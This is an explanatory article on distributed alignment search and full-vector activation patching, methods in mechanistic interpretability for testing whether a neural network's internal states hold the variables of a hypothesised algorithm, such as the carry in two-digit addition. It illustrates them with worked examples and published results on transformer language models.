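# Distributed alignment search and full-vector patching for matching neural representations to causal variables

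## What does it mean for a network to contain a variable of an algorithm?

Distributed alignment search (DAS) and full-vector patching are methods for testing whether a neural network solves a task by a particular algorithm. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies what computation a trained network carries out. A researcher starts with a guess, such as that a language model adds two numbers the way schoolchildren do, with a carry. The researcher then copies part of the network's internal state from a run on one input into a run on another, and checks whether the output changes as it would if that part held the carry. Full-vector patching copies a whole vector of activations, while DAS copies a smaller part of the vector, chosen by a training procedure.

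A programmer can point to the line of code where a variable gets its value, but nobody wrote or labelled the numbers in a trained network. Both methods therefore need a definition of what it means for one of the network's states to be a variable, such as the carry in addition, and a way to test whether it is.

### The network and the algorithm

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for each token position. At each position, a stack of layers updates this vector, with each layer adding its update to the vector already there. This running vector is called the residual stream. Each update depends partly on the vectors at other positions, which components called attention heads bring in. After the last layer,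 the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token that could come next. A layer and a token position together specify a site, where a researcher can read or overwrite a vector.

The algorithm takes the form of a causal model: a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule that computes it from other variables. Input variables depend on no other variable, output variables feed into none, and intermediate variables lie between them. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, write two-digit addition this way. The inputs are the tens and ones digits of the two numbers, $x_{10}, x_1$ and $y_{10}, y_1$. The intermediate variable is the carry:

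$$C = 1 \text{ if } x_1 + y_1 \geq 10, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The last digit of the answer is the remainder of $x_1 + y_1$ after division by 10, and the digits before it are $x_{10} + y_{10} + C$.

An intervention on a causal model sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its own rule, and lets the later rules run as usual. For 17+25, the carry is 1 and the output is 42. Fixing the carry at 0 changes the output to 32, because the tens digits now add up to 3 and the last digit stays 2. The network is also a causal model, in which the activations are the variables and the arithmetic of the layers provides the rules. A researcher intervenes on it by overwriting some activations and running the remaining layers.

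### Why reading the variable off is not enough

An easier approach would be to look for the carry with a linear probe, without changing anything in the network. A linear probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activation vectors to predict some property of the input. It computes $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the activation vector, $W$ and $b$ are learned numbers, and $g$ turns $Wh + b$ into a prediction. If the probe predicts the carry accurately, the vector contains information about the carry. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that this information may be a leftover from earlier processing that no later computation uses.

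*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a small network that adds three digits $i$, $j$ and $k$. It computes three hidden numbers, $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$, and its output has a weight of one on $i+j+k$ and zero on the other two. Overwriting the hidden number $i+j$ with any value therefore leaves the output unchanged, even though a probe can read $i+j$ off the network without error. The probe's success does not show that the network adds the first two digits and then the third.

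Trained networks show the same gap. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe trained on the residual stream at a language model's last layer recovered the right answer on 74% of trials the model had answered wrongly, 37 times the rate of chance. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They broke the activations down into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped the model's output in up to 27% of cases, compared with about 6% when they removed an equal number that mattered only to the probe. The size of the gap depends on the model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested directions that encode a concept's broader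 category. Two Llama models did fairly well on both decoding and causal influence, while Qwen3 14B often combined reasonable decoding with weak influence.

A probe can also miss information that the network uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens, to count squares and rectangles. In the middle layers, a probe did poorly at reading the total count from a patch containing an object, yet copying in that patch's vector from another image flipped the model's answer from 1 to 2 or back. In the last layers, the probe was more than 90% accurate, but the same kind of copying did not change the answer.

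With three or four objects in the image, the copied vectors moved the count towards that of the other image but often not all the way. The vectors influenced the answer without holding an exact count. To show that a network contains a variable of an algorithm, an intervention has to change the output to the particular value that the algorithm predicts.

### Swapping the carry

The interchange intervention is the experiment that checks this. It uses two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the network on the source and records the state of some part of it, then runs the network on the base with that part overwritten by the recorded state. If $b$ is the base, $s$ the source, $\Pi$ the chosen part and $\Pi(s)$ its state on the source, the resulting output of the network $N$ is

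$$N_{\Pi \leftarrow \Pi(s)}(b).$$

The same operation works on the algorithm: run it on the base while one variable keeps the value it takes on the source.

Mueller and colleagues illustrate this with the base input 17+25 and the source input 30+47. In the source, the ones digits sum to 7, so the carry is 0. Putting that 0 into the run on 17+25 changes the algorithm's answer from 42 to 32. The researcher then makes the corresponding swap in the part of the network that supposedly holds the carry. If the network also answers 32, it passes the test. If it still answers 42, either that part does not affect the answer or it does not distinguish the two carries. An answer of 77, the sum in the source, would mean that the swap transferred far more than the carry.

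Passing this test once is weak evidence, since a network can output 32 for other reasons. We can also test the reverse: with base 30+47 and source 17+25, the carry changes from 0 to 1, so the answer should go from 77 to 87. A convincing case needs many such pairs. The tests may also fail altogether, because a network could add correctly by a method that doesn't use a carry.

### From single swaps to a definition

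To run these tests, a researcher has to say which part of the network goes with which variable. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, the paper that introduced DAS, call this pairing an alignment. (The word has nothing to do here with making AI safe.) An alignment assigns to each variable $X$ of the algorithm a part $\Pi_X$ of the network, together with a translation that turns states of that part into values of the variable:

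$$\tau_X : \text{states of } \Pi_X \rightarrow \text{values of } X.$$

For the carry, $\tau$ would map some states to 0 and others to 1. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a rule for constructing this map without inspecting the numbers in each state: a state that arises on some input translates to the value the algorithm computes on the same input. The carry of 30+47 is 0, so $\tau$ maps the state recorded on that input to 0. If two inputs lead to an identical state but have different carries, no consistent translation exists and the alignment is wrong.

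With an alignment in hand, the claim that a network implements an algorithm gets an exact meaning. The algorithm $A$ is a causal abstraction of the network $N$ if it makes no difference whether one intervenes on the network and then translates the result, or translates first and then intervenes on the algorithm. For every input $x$ and every intervention that sets a part $I$ of the network to a state $i$ that has a translation,

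$$\tau\big(N_{I \leftarrow i}(x)\big) = A_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big).$$

In mathematical terms, intervention and translation commute. In practice, researchers check the equation with interchange interventions, because these insert states that the network actually produces. Geiger and colleagues (2021) give the example of a network that adds three digits, with the hypothesis that it first computes $x+y$ and then adds $z$. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6), replacing the base's intermediate sum with the source's should give 4+5+3 = 12. Three digits allow 1,000 possible inputs, and so a million ordered pairs of base and source. The definition requires a match on every pair.

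Trained networks rarely manage that, so researchers report how often the match occurs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of tested pairs on which network and algorithm give the same output after the swap. For a set $D$ of pairs,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,s) \in D} \mathbb{1}\big[\, N_{\Pi_X \leftarrow \Pi_X(s)}(b) = A_{X \leftarrow X(s)}(b) \,\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

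### What the score leaves open

An IIA of 100% means that every tested swap had the predicted result. The score expected by chance is harder to determine, and it is usually not zero. If a swap merely randomized a yes-or-no output, the network and the algorithm would still agree half the time.

A swap that has no effect can score just as well. Of the 100 possible pairs of ones digits, 45 produce a carry, so two sums drawn at random have different carries only about half the time. When the carries match, the algorithm predicts no change, so a swap at a site irrelevant to addition agrees with it perfectly. Mueller and colleagues use random pairs for half of their addition test. The other half uses pairs like base 17+75 and source 11+71, where the carries differ and the answer has to change. A swap with no effect would score about 25% on that mixture. Chance level thus depends on the choice of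 pairs, and an IIA of 50% could be a real finding on this mixture but not on random pairs alone.

Researchers usually also discard inputs that the model gets wrong. Mueller and colleagues drop every example on which the model errs on either the base or the source. The algorithm always adds correctly, so if a model answers 43 to 17+25 without any intervention, a mismatch after the swap may reflect the model's poor arithmetic rather than where it keeps the carry. When base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA is the model's ordinary accuracy. Filtering separates the model's arithmetic ability from the location of the carry, but the result covers only the cases in which the model succeeds, and the algorithm doesn't explain the model's mistakes. For some models, filtering leaves few or no examples. Meta's Llama-3.1 8B solves 95% of the benchmark's additions, while GPT-2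 Small, a much smaller model that OpenAI released in 2019, solves none.

### The first searches

The practice of swapping states to study language models developed in 2020 through two pieces of work with different aims. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) adapted a method from medical statistics for estimating how much of a drug's effect passes through an intermediate step. Statisticians can't observe how the same patient would have fared without the drug, but researchers can rerun a network on the same input with any change they choose. After "The nurse said that", the model they examined gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 2.4% and 31.5%. They then kept "nurse" in the sentence, set individual neurons or attention heads to the values they take when the sentence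 is changed, and measured how much the relative probability of "she" and "he" shifted. In GPT-2 Small, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads matched the effect of changing all of them. The method measures how much a component affects the output, but it does not test which variable the component holds.

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, added an algorithm to compare with the network. They trained BERT, a language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For instance, "The children are not holding plants" implies that they are not holding flowers, but the reverse doesn't hold. The proposed algorithm finds the relation between the two words that differ and reverses it if the sentence contains "not". They wanted to know whether BERT stores that word relation anywhere.

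They considered 36 sites. Testing every pair of their 2,678 examples at a single site took about 7 million swaps, and testing all 36 would have taken almost 300 million, which was more than they could run. So they sampled swaps at each site and fully tested only the most promising one. They found a group of 98 examples at that site within which every swap gave the predicted output. If the swaps had scrambled the output at random, even a group of about 20 would have been extremely unlikely. But 98 is a small fraction of 2,678, and a site they had not fully tested might have done better.

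The 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues linked this approach to the theory of causal abstraction and repeated the analysis on a harder inference task. Probes detected the relation between two noun phrases at nearly every site in BERT, but swaps had the right effect at only a few. The search was still slow. Covering whole vectors at a hand-picked set of positions took 154 experiments averaging 1.15 hours each, or more than a week of computing. Searching within the vectors was infeasible because a BERT vector has 768 numbers, which gives 2^768 possible subsets.

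Even a complete search could have come back empty-handed, because it assumed that each variable has a group of neurons to itself. In the DAS paper Geiger and colleagues show what goes wrong with a network that computes "p and q" from two hidden neurons, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

$$h_1 = \cos(20^\circ)\,p - \sin(20^\circ)\,q, \qquad h_2 = \sin(20^\circ)\,p + \cos(20^\circ)\,q.$$

The network outputs "true" when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8, which is correct on all four inputs. If $h_1$ held $p$, then replacing its value on a base input where only $q$ is true with its value on a source input where both are true should make the network output "true", because the algorithm would then have two true values. But $h_1$ becomes 0.60 while $h_2$ stays at 0.94, and their sum of 1.54 is too small, so the network outputs "false". Swapping only $h_2$ fails on the same pair, and swapping both neurons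 replaces $q$ along with $p$. No group of neurons passes the test, even though the network contains and uses both values. Each value is spread over the two neurons, and rotating the coordinate axes by 20 degrees separates them completely. DAS learns such a rotation by gradient descent instead of searching over groups of neurons.

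## What does swapping a whole activation vector show?

Full-vector patching replaces the whole activation vector at one site, without searching for a rotation. The researcher chooses only the site and the pairs of inputs.

### From three runs to a map

*PatchLens* (2026) describes the procedure as three runs of the model. The first processes the source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris". The second processes the base prompt, "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The third repeats the base prompt but replaces the vector at one layer and one token position with the vector from the source run. The new vector affects later layers at its own position and, through the attention heads, at positions to its right. It doesn't affect positions to its left because attention in these models only reaches back to earlier tokens.

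If the answer changes to "Paris", the copied vector was enough to change it in this context. If it remains "Rome", the information that separates the two landmarks was elsewhere or in several places. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the result often falls in between. "Paris" may gain probability without overtaking "Rome". Comparing the two words' scores would detect this change, but interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) would not.

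To locate a variable, the researcher repeats the third run at other sites with many pairs of inputs and compares the answers with the causal model's, which gives an IIA for each site. Plotting these scores by layer and position produces a map of the network. When prompts differ in length, positions on the map are defined by role, such as "the letter of the correct option" or "the last token", because the same role falls at different token positions in different prompts.

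A successful swap provides little information at two places on the map. If the inputs differ in a single token, replacing that token's vector before the first layer turns the base into the source. The model computes its next word from the last layer's vector at the final position, so a swap there always produces the source's answer. Swaps at the sites in between show where the model computes a result and where it moves it.

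Full-vector patching requires no training and no choice of subspace dimension, which makes it a natural baseline for learned subspaces. A high score can't come from a flexible search that has fitted the data, although picking the best of many sites is still a form of selection. Like other interchange interventions, the method inserts a state that the network really computes, whereas older techniques overwrite activations with zeros or add random noise to them. Heimersheim and Nanda object that zero has no special meaning for an activation, and that results with noise depend heavily on the amount, since a model can still recover the right answer with slightly less noise than a well-known early study used. Full-vector patching avoids both problems for the inserted vector, but it leaves the network with a source vector at one position and base vectors at the others, a combination that may not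 arise on any input.

### One vector, two variables

A vector can hold several variables, and swapping the whole vector replaces them all, as with $p$ and $q$ in the two-neuron network. The same problem arises with multiple-choice questions, where the two variables are closely related. Mueller and colleagues propose that a model answers these questions by first computing the position of the right option, a number from 1 to 4, and then looking up the letter at that position. Their causal model represents the position as $X_{\text{Order}}$ and the letter as $O_{\text{Answer}}$.

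Suppose the base input states that salmon meat is pink and asks for its color, with the options A gray, B black, C white and D pink. The right answer is D, in position 4. What a swap can reveal depends on how the source differs:

| Options in the source | Source's answer | Prediction if the site holds the position | Prediction if it holds the letter | Prediction if it holds neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
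| A gray, B black, C pink, D white | C | C | C | D |
| E gray, Z black, F white, L pink | L | D | L | D |
| E gray, Z black, F pink, L white | F | C | F | D |

The first source moves the correct option but keeps the letters, so an answer of C fits both hypotheses. The second source changes only the letters. Patching from it can identify a site that holds the letter, but can't distinguish a site that holds the position from an irrelevant one. The third source changes both the position and the letters, so the two hypotheses predict different answers. If the network outputs C, the vector carried position 3 from the source, and the network looked up the letter at that position in the base's list. If it outputs F, the vector must have carried the letter itself, because F isn't among the base's options.

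Even the third source can't separate two variables that share a vector. If the copied vector holds both "position 3" and "F", the swap puts both into the base run, and the answer depends on which of them the later layers use. An answer of F would not show that the vector lacks the position. A whole-vector swap also can't set the position to 3 while leaving the letter at D.

Mueller and colleagues used sources of the third kind on Google's Gemma-2 2B. Whole-vector swaps transferred the letter only at the last layer of the final token, where they cannot fail. The researchers attribute this to the letter being mixed with information about order. DAS could separate the two at almost every layer, so the failed swaps did not mean that the letter was absent.

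### Retrieving one of several entities

Whole-vector swaps can still reveal that a site holds several variables if the inputs are well chosen. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied how a model answers a question about one person after reading who loves which food. Earlier work pointed to a positional mechanism, in which the model finds which group in the list the question is about and retrieves the answer from that position. The evidence was strong for lists of two or three groups and weaker for lists of seven.

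They compared this with two alternatives. In the lexical mechanism, the model uses the name in the question to find the group containing it. In the reflexive mechanism, it keeps a pointer to the answer word itself and follows the pointer to that word in the prompt. The pointer helps because attention can't draw on later words. In "Tim loves tea. Who loves tea?", the vector at "Tim" cannot contain anything about "tea", so the model can't find "Tim" by searching for a name labelled with "tea". But the model can copy a pointer to "Tim" forward to "tea" and from there to the question.

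The following pair of inputs separates the three hypotheses:

| | Base | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Group 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Group 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Group 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Answer | tea | pie |

The question in the source is about the second group. If the copied vector holds that position, the model should answer "jam", which is in the second group of the base. If it holds the name "Ann", the model should answer "ale", and if it holds a pointer to "pie", the model should answer "pie". If the swap has no effect, the answer remains "tea".

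The researchers swapped the whole vector at the last token, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. They tested nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 groups, the positional hypothesis predicted the answer well when the position copied from the source was near the beginning or end of the list. For middle positions, it predicted only about 20% of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model's answers. Many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the predicted one, as if the model represented the position only imprecisely.

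In the middle of the list, the other two mechanisms, reflexive and lexical, had more influence. Their relative influence depended on the answer's position within its group. In groups of three items, such as a person, a style of music and an instrument, the reflexive mechanism was the main influence when the answer was the first item, the lexical mechanism was the main influence when it was the last, and both contributed when it was the middle item.

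Longer lists also make longer prompts, and prompt length alone could have caused the U. To check, the researchers padded the shorter prompts with filler sentences until they were as long as those with 20 groups. The results changed little, so the number of groups matters more than the length of the text. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, reproduced the U in the same Gemma model with ten groups. The positional hypothesis held for the first three groups and the last one but failed for the six in between, although the model answered more than 98% of the questions correctly without intervention. Li, Tan and colleagues then used the swap results to sort inputs by whether the hypothesis held for them.

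In this design, "pie" is both the word the pointer leads to and the source's answer, so a vector that already held the finished answer would also pass the test for a pointer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which the source's answer was a word missing from the base, such as "cod". A vector holding the finished answer should still make the model answer "cod", whereas a pointer to "cod" would have nothing to point to. The model did not answer "cod" after this swap, but it did when they made the swap one layer later, after retrieval, which rules out the explanation that the model avoids words that are not in its prompt.

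Finally, they combined the three mechanisms in a formula for the score that the model gives to the answer in group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbb{1}[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbb{1}[i = i_R].$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select, which are 2, 1 and 3 in the example. The first term is a bell curve centered on $i_P$, and its width $\sigma$ varies with the position. Each of the other terms adds to the score of one group. The weights $w$ and the width come from fitting the formula to the results of swaps.

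On combinations of groups held out from the fitting, the formula's probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the Gemma model's, where 1 means identical. The positional hypothesis alone, which puts all the probability on one group, scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for equal probabilities on every group. Part of the gap between 0.44 and 0.95 comes from the blur, because a bell curve without the lexical and reflexive terms scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which item the question asked for. The 0.95 is for probabilities averaged over 150 swaps per combination, so it does not mean that the formula predicts 95% of individual answers.

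### What the input pair brings out

A patch can only reveal information that differs between the base and the source, so it misses components that do the same work on both inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". If the source is an Italian version of the sentence, patching finds where the model represents the language. If the source is "The Louvre is in", patching finds where the model handles the landmark. If one prompt is about the landmark's city and the other is about its country, patching finds what determines which fact the model recalls.

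Small changes to the source's wording can matter as much. In the much-studied indirect object identification (IOI) task, a model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". If the source has Mary giving the apple instead, the answer changes to "John", and its position in the opening pair of names changes from first to second. If the source also reverses the opening to "John and Mary", the answer is still "John", but its position is first, as in the original sentence. Patching from the first source can't distinguish a site that holds the name from one that holds its position, whereas patching from the second tests for the name alone.

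A poor choice of pairs can make a site seem to hold a variable that it doesn't. Mueller and colleagues looked for the carry in Llama-3.1 8B using only pairs like 17+75 and 11+71. Whole-vector swaps seemed to locate it at the last token in the middle layers. But without its carry, 17+75 comes to 82, which is also the correct answer to 11+71, so a site that holds the answer, or just its tens digit, would also pass this test. The effect disappeared with random pairs, where swapping the carry and swapping the answer usually predict different numbers. The researchers concluded that the site probably represents the tens digit of the answer.

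### When one position is not enough

A variable may be spread over several token positions, so patching only one of them can fail even when the model uses the variable. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the three kinds of information at the words in the list as well as at the last token. One of their base inputs puts a pen in box A and a ball in box Q, and asks where the ball is. The source lists the two boxes in the opposite order. To test whether the vectors at the letters encode their place in the list, the researchers replaced the vectors at both "A" and "Q" with those from the source. "A" is then marked as second, so a model that searches by position should answer "A" instead of "Q". Replacing only the vector at "Q" would leave both letters marked as first. Swapping both vectors worked about as well as the swaps at the last token.

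The model also copies some information about the word in the question to the next token. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues blocked attention from the last token to that word, accuracy fell from 98% to 37%. Also blocking attention to the next token reduced accuracy to 8%, but blocking attention to the next token alone lowered it by only one percentage point. The copy makes little difference while the original is available, so an experiment on the next token alone would not detect it.

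Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain why the direction of a swap matters. Suppose a later component is active only if A and B are both on. If both are off in the base and on in the source, swapping A alone changes nothing, because B is still off. If the base and source are exchanged, swapping either A or B turns the component off. For a component that needs only A or B, the pattern is reversed. Running each pair in both directions can therefore reveal components that a single direction misses. Some attention heads act as backups, becoming active only when others fail. In one case, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the patch's measured effect was less than a third of the original heads' contribution.

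Researchers can patch several positions together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A 20-token prompt has more than a million sets of positions at each layer. Larger sets also make the test easier to pass. If the two prompts have the same length, replacing the vectors at every position of a layer reproduces the source run from there on, so the model gives the source's answer whatever algorithm it uses.

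## How does distributed alignment search find a subspace?

Distributed alignment search (DAS) swaps only part of an activation vector, so it can replace one variable and leave the others in that vector unchanged. The part it swaps is a subspace, which consists of one or more directions in the space of activation vectors and all their linear combinations. These directions need not line up with individual neurons. In the two-neuron network for "p and q", each variable takes up a single direction, so a reader can work through the whole swap by hand.

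### Undoing the rotation

When only $q$ was true in the base input and both values were true in the source input, copying the neuron $h_1$ from the source into the base failed because $h_1 + h_2$ stayed below the 1.8 needed for "true".

Geiger and colleagues first rotate both activation vectors by 20 degrees in the opposite direction, which undoes the rotation in the network's weights. In the new coordinates the first number is $p$ and the second is $q$:

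| | Neurons $(h_1, h_2)$ | Rotated coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Base | (−0.34, 0.94) | (0, 1) |
| Source | (0.60, 1.28) | (1, 1) |
| Base with the source's first coordinate | (0.60, 1.28) | (1, 1) |

The swap now replaces only $p$. Rotating the result back to neuron coordinates gives $h_1 + h_2 = 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88$, so the network outputs "true".

On this pair the new vector equals the source's, so swapping the whole vector would also have worked. The two methods give different results when only $p$ is true in the source. The network answers "false" on that source, so it also answers "false" after a whole-vector swap. The rotated swap combines the source's true $p$ with the base's true $q$, so the network answers "true", even though it answers "false" on each input alone.

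The neuron $h_1$ nearly passes the test. Copying it gives the wrong answer on only one of the 16 ordered pairs of inputs, the first pair above, so its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 94%. The algorithm's answer after the swap is "false" on 12 of the 16 pairs, so a network that always answered "false" would score 75%. A researcher who tested a sample of pairs could easily miss the one failure and conclude that $h_1$ holds $p$.

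### The swap as a formula

When $p$ changes from 0 to 1, the network's activation vector moves by $(\cos 20^\circ, \sin 20^\circ)$, or about (0.94, 0.34). Call this direction $d$, and let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be the activation vectors on the base and the source. The rotated swap then has a short form:

$$h' = h_b + d\,d^\top (h_s - h_b).$$

The product $d^\top (h_s - h_b)$ is a single number, the distance from base to source along $d$. Multiplying it by $d$ gives a step in that direction, which leaves the rest of $h_b$ unchanged. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) uses this one-direction version to study how language models link a question word such as "who" to the gap it leaves later in the sentence. The source contains the question word and the base does not. If the direction carries that information, the swap should move the model's prediction from "him", which would fill the gap, towards a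 question mark.

Most variables in a language model need more than one direction. For $k$ directions, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, write the swap as

$$h' = h_b + P P^\top (h_s - h_b),$$

where $P$ is a matrix with $k$ columns, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. If $k$ equals the length of the activation vector, $PP^\top$ is the identity matrix and $h' = h_s$, which is full-vector patching. If each column picks out a single neuron, the formula describes swapping a group of neurons. Both of these older experiments are therefore special cases with a fixed $P$.

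Geiger and colleagues describe the same operation with a square orthogonal matrix $R$, which rotates the whole vector. The researcher multiplies both vectors by $R$, copies the first $k$ coordinates from source to base, and multiplies by $R^{-1}$ to return to the neurons. To see that this gives the same result, let $P^\top$ be the first $k$ rows of $R$ and $Q^\top$ the remaining rows. Because $R$ is orthogonal, $PP^\top + QQ^\top = I$, and so

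$$h' = PP^\top h_s + QQ^\top h_b = PP^\top h_s + (I - PP^\top)\,h_b.$$

*What is DAS doing?*, a set of notes on the method, illustrates this with base $(a, b, c, d)$ and source $(e, f, g, h)$. If the variable takes up the second and third coordinates, the result is $(a, f, g, d)$. Moving those coordinates to the front, swapping in the source values and moving them back gives the same result as replacing them by projection.

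The version with $P$ has fewer numbers to learn than the version with $R$. For a two-dimensional subspace of a vector with 512 entries, $P$ has 1,024 entries and $R$ has about 262,000. Using $P$ also makes it clear that DAS identifies a subspace and not particular axes within it. Rotating the columns of $P$ among themselves leaves $PP^\top$ unchanged, so a single column of a learned $P$ has no meaning of its own.

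An algorithm with several variables needs a separate subspace for each. Geiger and colleagues allow a different source $s_j$ for each variable and define the swap as

$$h' = R^{-1}\Big(\mathrm{Proj}_{Y_0}(R h_b) + \sum_{j} \mathrm{Proj}_{Y_j}(R h_{s_j})\Big).$$

Here $Y_j$ is the set of rotated coordinates for variable $j$, $Y_0$ is the set that keeps its base values, and $\mathrm{Proj}$ keeps the coordinates in one set and sets the others to zero. The sets don't overlap, so copying one variable doesn't change the others. In the two-neuron network, we can take a base input where both values are false, copy $p$ from an input where only $p$ is true, and copy $q$ from an input where only $q$ is true. The network answers "false" on all three inputs, but "true" after we copy both values.

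### Learning the rotation

In the two-neuron network, the right rotation can be worked out from the weights. For a trained network, nobody knows the rotation in advance, so DAS learns it from example swaps, using the causal model to determine the correct output for each one.

Geiger's programming tutorial, *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*, demonstrates this on a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. The algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. On the base BBCD, only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false". On the source ABCC, only the second pair matches, so the answer is also "false". If the base takes the source's value for whether the first pair matches, neither pair counts as a match, and the algorithm answers "true". This answer becomes the training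 label for the swap.

The small networks in the tutorial have a single activation vector per layer. Replacing the whole vector would reproduce the source's run and its answer, "false", so full-vector patching could not test the hypothesis.

Training adjusts $R$ so that the network gives high probability to the causal model's answer. With $y^*$ for that answer, the usual loss is the cross-entropy

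$$\mathcal{L}(R) = -\sum_{(b,s)} \log p_N\big(y^* \mid b,\ h_b \leftarrow h'\big),$$

where $p_N$ is the probability that the network gives to $y^*$ when $h'$ replaces $h_b$. If the answer has several tokens, the loss can include a term for each, as in *Beyond the Readout* (2026), a study of how models represent numbers in text and images.

The aim is a high IIA, but gradient descent can't maximize IIA directly because it changes in jumps. In the two-neuron network, every direction between about 14 and 23 degrees gives an IIA of 100%, so a small turn within that range leaves the IIA unchanged. Cross-entropy depends on the output probabilities, so small turns change it and gradient descent has a slope to follow.

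The gradient passes from the output back through the later layers to $R$, but the network's weights stay frozen and only $R$ changes. If the weights could change too, training might install the algorithm in the network instead of finding it there. Earlier researchers did this deliberately in interchange intervention training, which uses a similar loss to make networks conform to a chosen algorithm.

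An ordinary gradient step would also stretch $R$ and tilt its axes towards each other. Geiger and colleagues avoid this with a PyTorch function that keeps a trainable matrix orthogonal. The learned matrix may include a reflection as well as a rotation, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that a reflection doesn't change what the method can find.

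The pseudocode below covers one variable $X$ and one source. Its middle steps follow the code in Stanford NLP's *A Little Guide to Causal Abstraction*.

```
choose a site and a subspace size k
R = random orthogonal matrix

for each training pair (base, source):
    target = algorithm(base, with X set to its value on source)
    h_b = activation vector at the site on base
    h_s = activation vector at the site on source

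    r_b = R h_b
    r_s = R h_s
    r_b[first k entries] = r_s[first k entries]
    h_new = inverse(R) r_b

    p = frozen_network(base, with h_new at the site)
    loss = -log p[target]
    update R to reduce the loss, keeping it orthogonal

measure IIA on pairs that were not used for training
```

Gradient descent sets only the orientation of the subspace. The researcher still has to choose the site and the dimension $k$, usually by training a separate rotation for each combination and comparing the scores. *Beyond the Readout* compares subspaces of 16, 22 and 32 dimensions after equal amounts of training. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces this manual search with a method that also learns the subspace's size.

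Gradient descent can settle on a rotation that is only locally optimal, so the result depends on the starting point. Geiger and colleagues trained each rotation from three random starting points and reported the best result. They also computed their main scores on the training pairs, so those scores are somewhat optimistic. Sutter and colleagues measure IIA on pairs held out from training to test whether the subspace works on new inputs.

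DAS takes longer per hypothesis than a search over groups of neurons, but it covers far more possibilities. On the equality task, learning a rotation for one layer took 502 seconds. Geiger and colleagues tested 32 groups of neurons in 31 seconds, but there are about 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons out of 32, and testing them all at that speed would take more than 18 years.

### Two comparisons in a small network

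In their first experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network on hierarchical equality. Each object was a list of random numbers, so the network couldn't memorize them. It reached 100% accuracy, including on objects it had not seen in training. They then tested whether the network checks each pair separately, as the natural algorithm does.

Accuracy alone can't answer this, because other algorithms also solve the task. One checks only the first pair in an intermediate step and does everything else at the end. Another merely stores the first object and leaves all the comparing to the last step. Geiger and colleagues used DAS to test all three, with 16 or 32 neurons per layer and several subspace sizes. The best IIA for each was:

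| Intermediate variables | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each of the two pairs matches | 100% | 67% | 53% |
| Whether the first pair matches | 99% | 65% | 50% |
| The identity of the first object | 52% | 55% | 52% |

Half the labels were "true" and half were "false", so chance is 50%. The first layer therefore contains both comparisons in separate subspaces, but DAS found no usable copy of the first object in any layer. Small subspaces also worked. In the network with 16 neurons per layer, one direction per variable gave an IIA of 88% in the first layer, and two gave 97%. The 100% came from eight directions per variable, and the two sets of eight together fill the whole layer.

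Groups of neurons did much worse. A brute-force search for the two comparisons in the first layer reached 60%. Geiger and colleagues also replaced the learned rotation with the closest matching assignment of individual neurons, which scored 73%. The 60% understates what neurons can do, because the search tried only groups of adjacent neurons, and the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. A search without that restriction would have reached at least 73% and might have found a better assignment, but the gap to 100% is wide.

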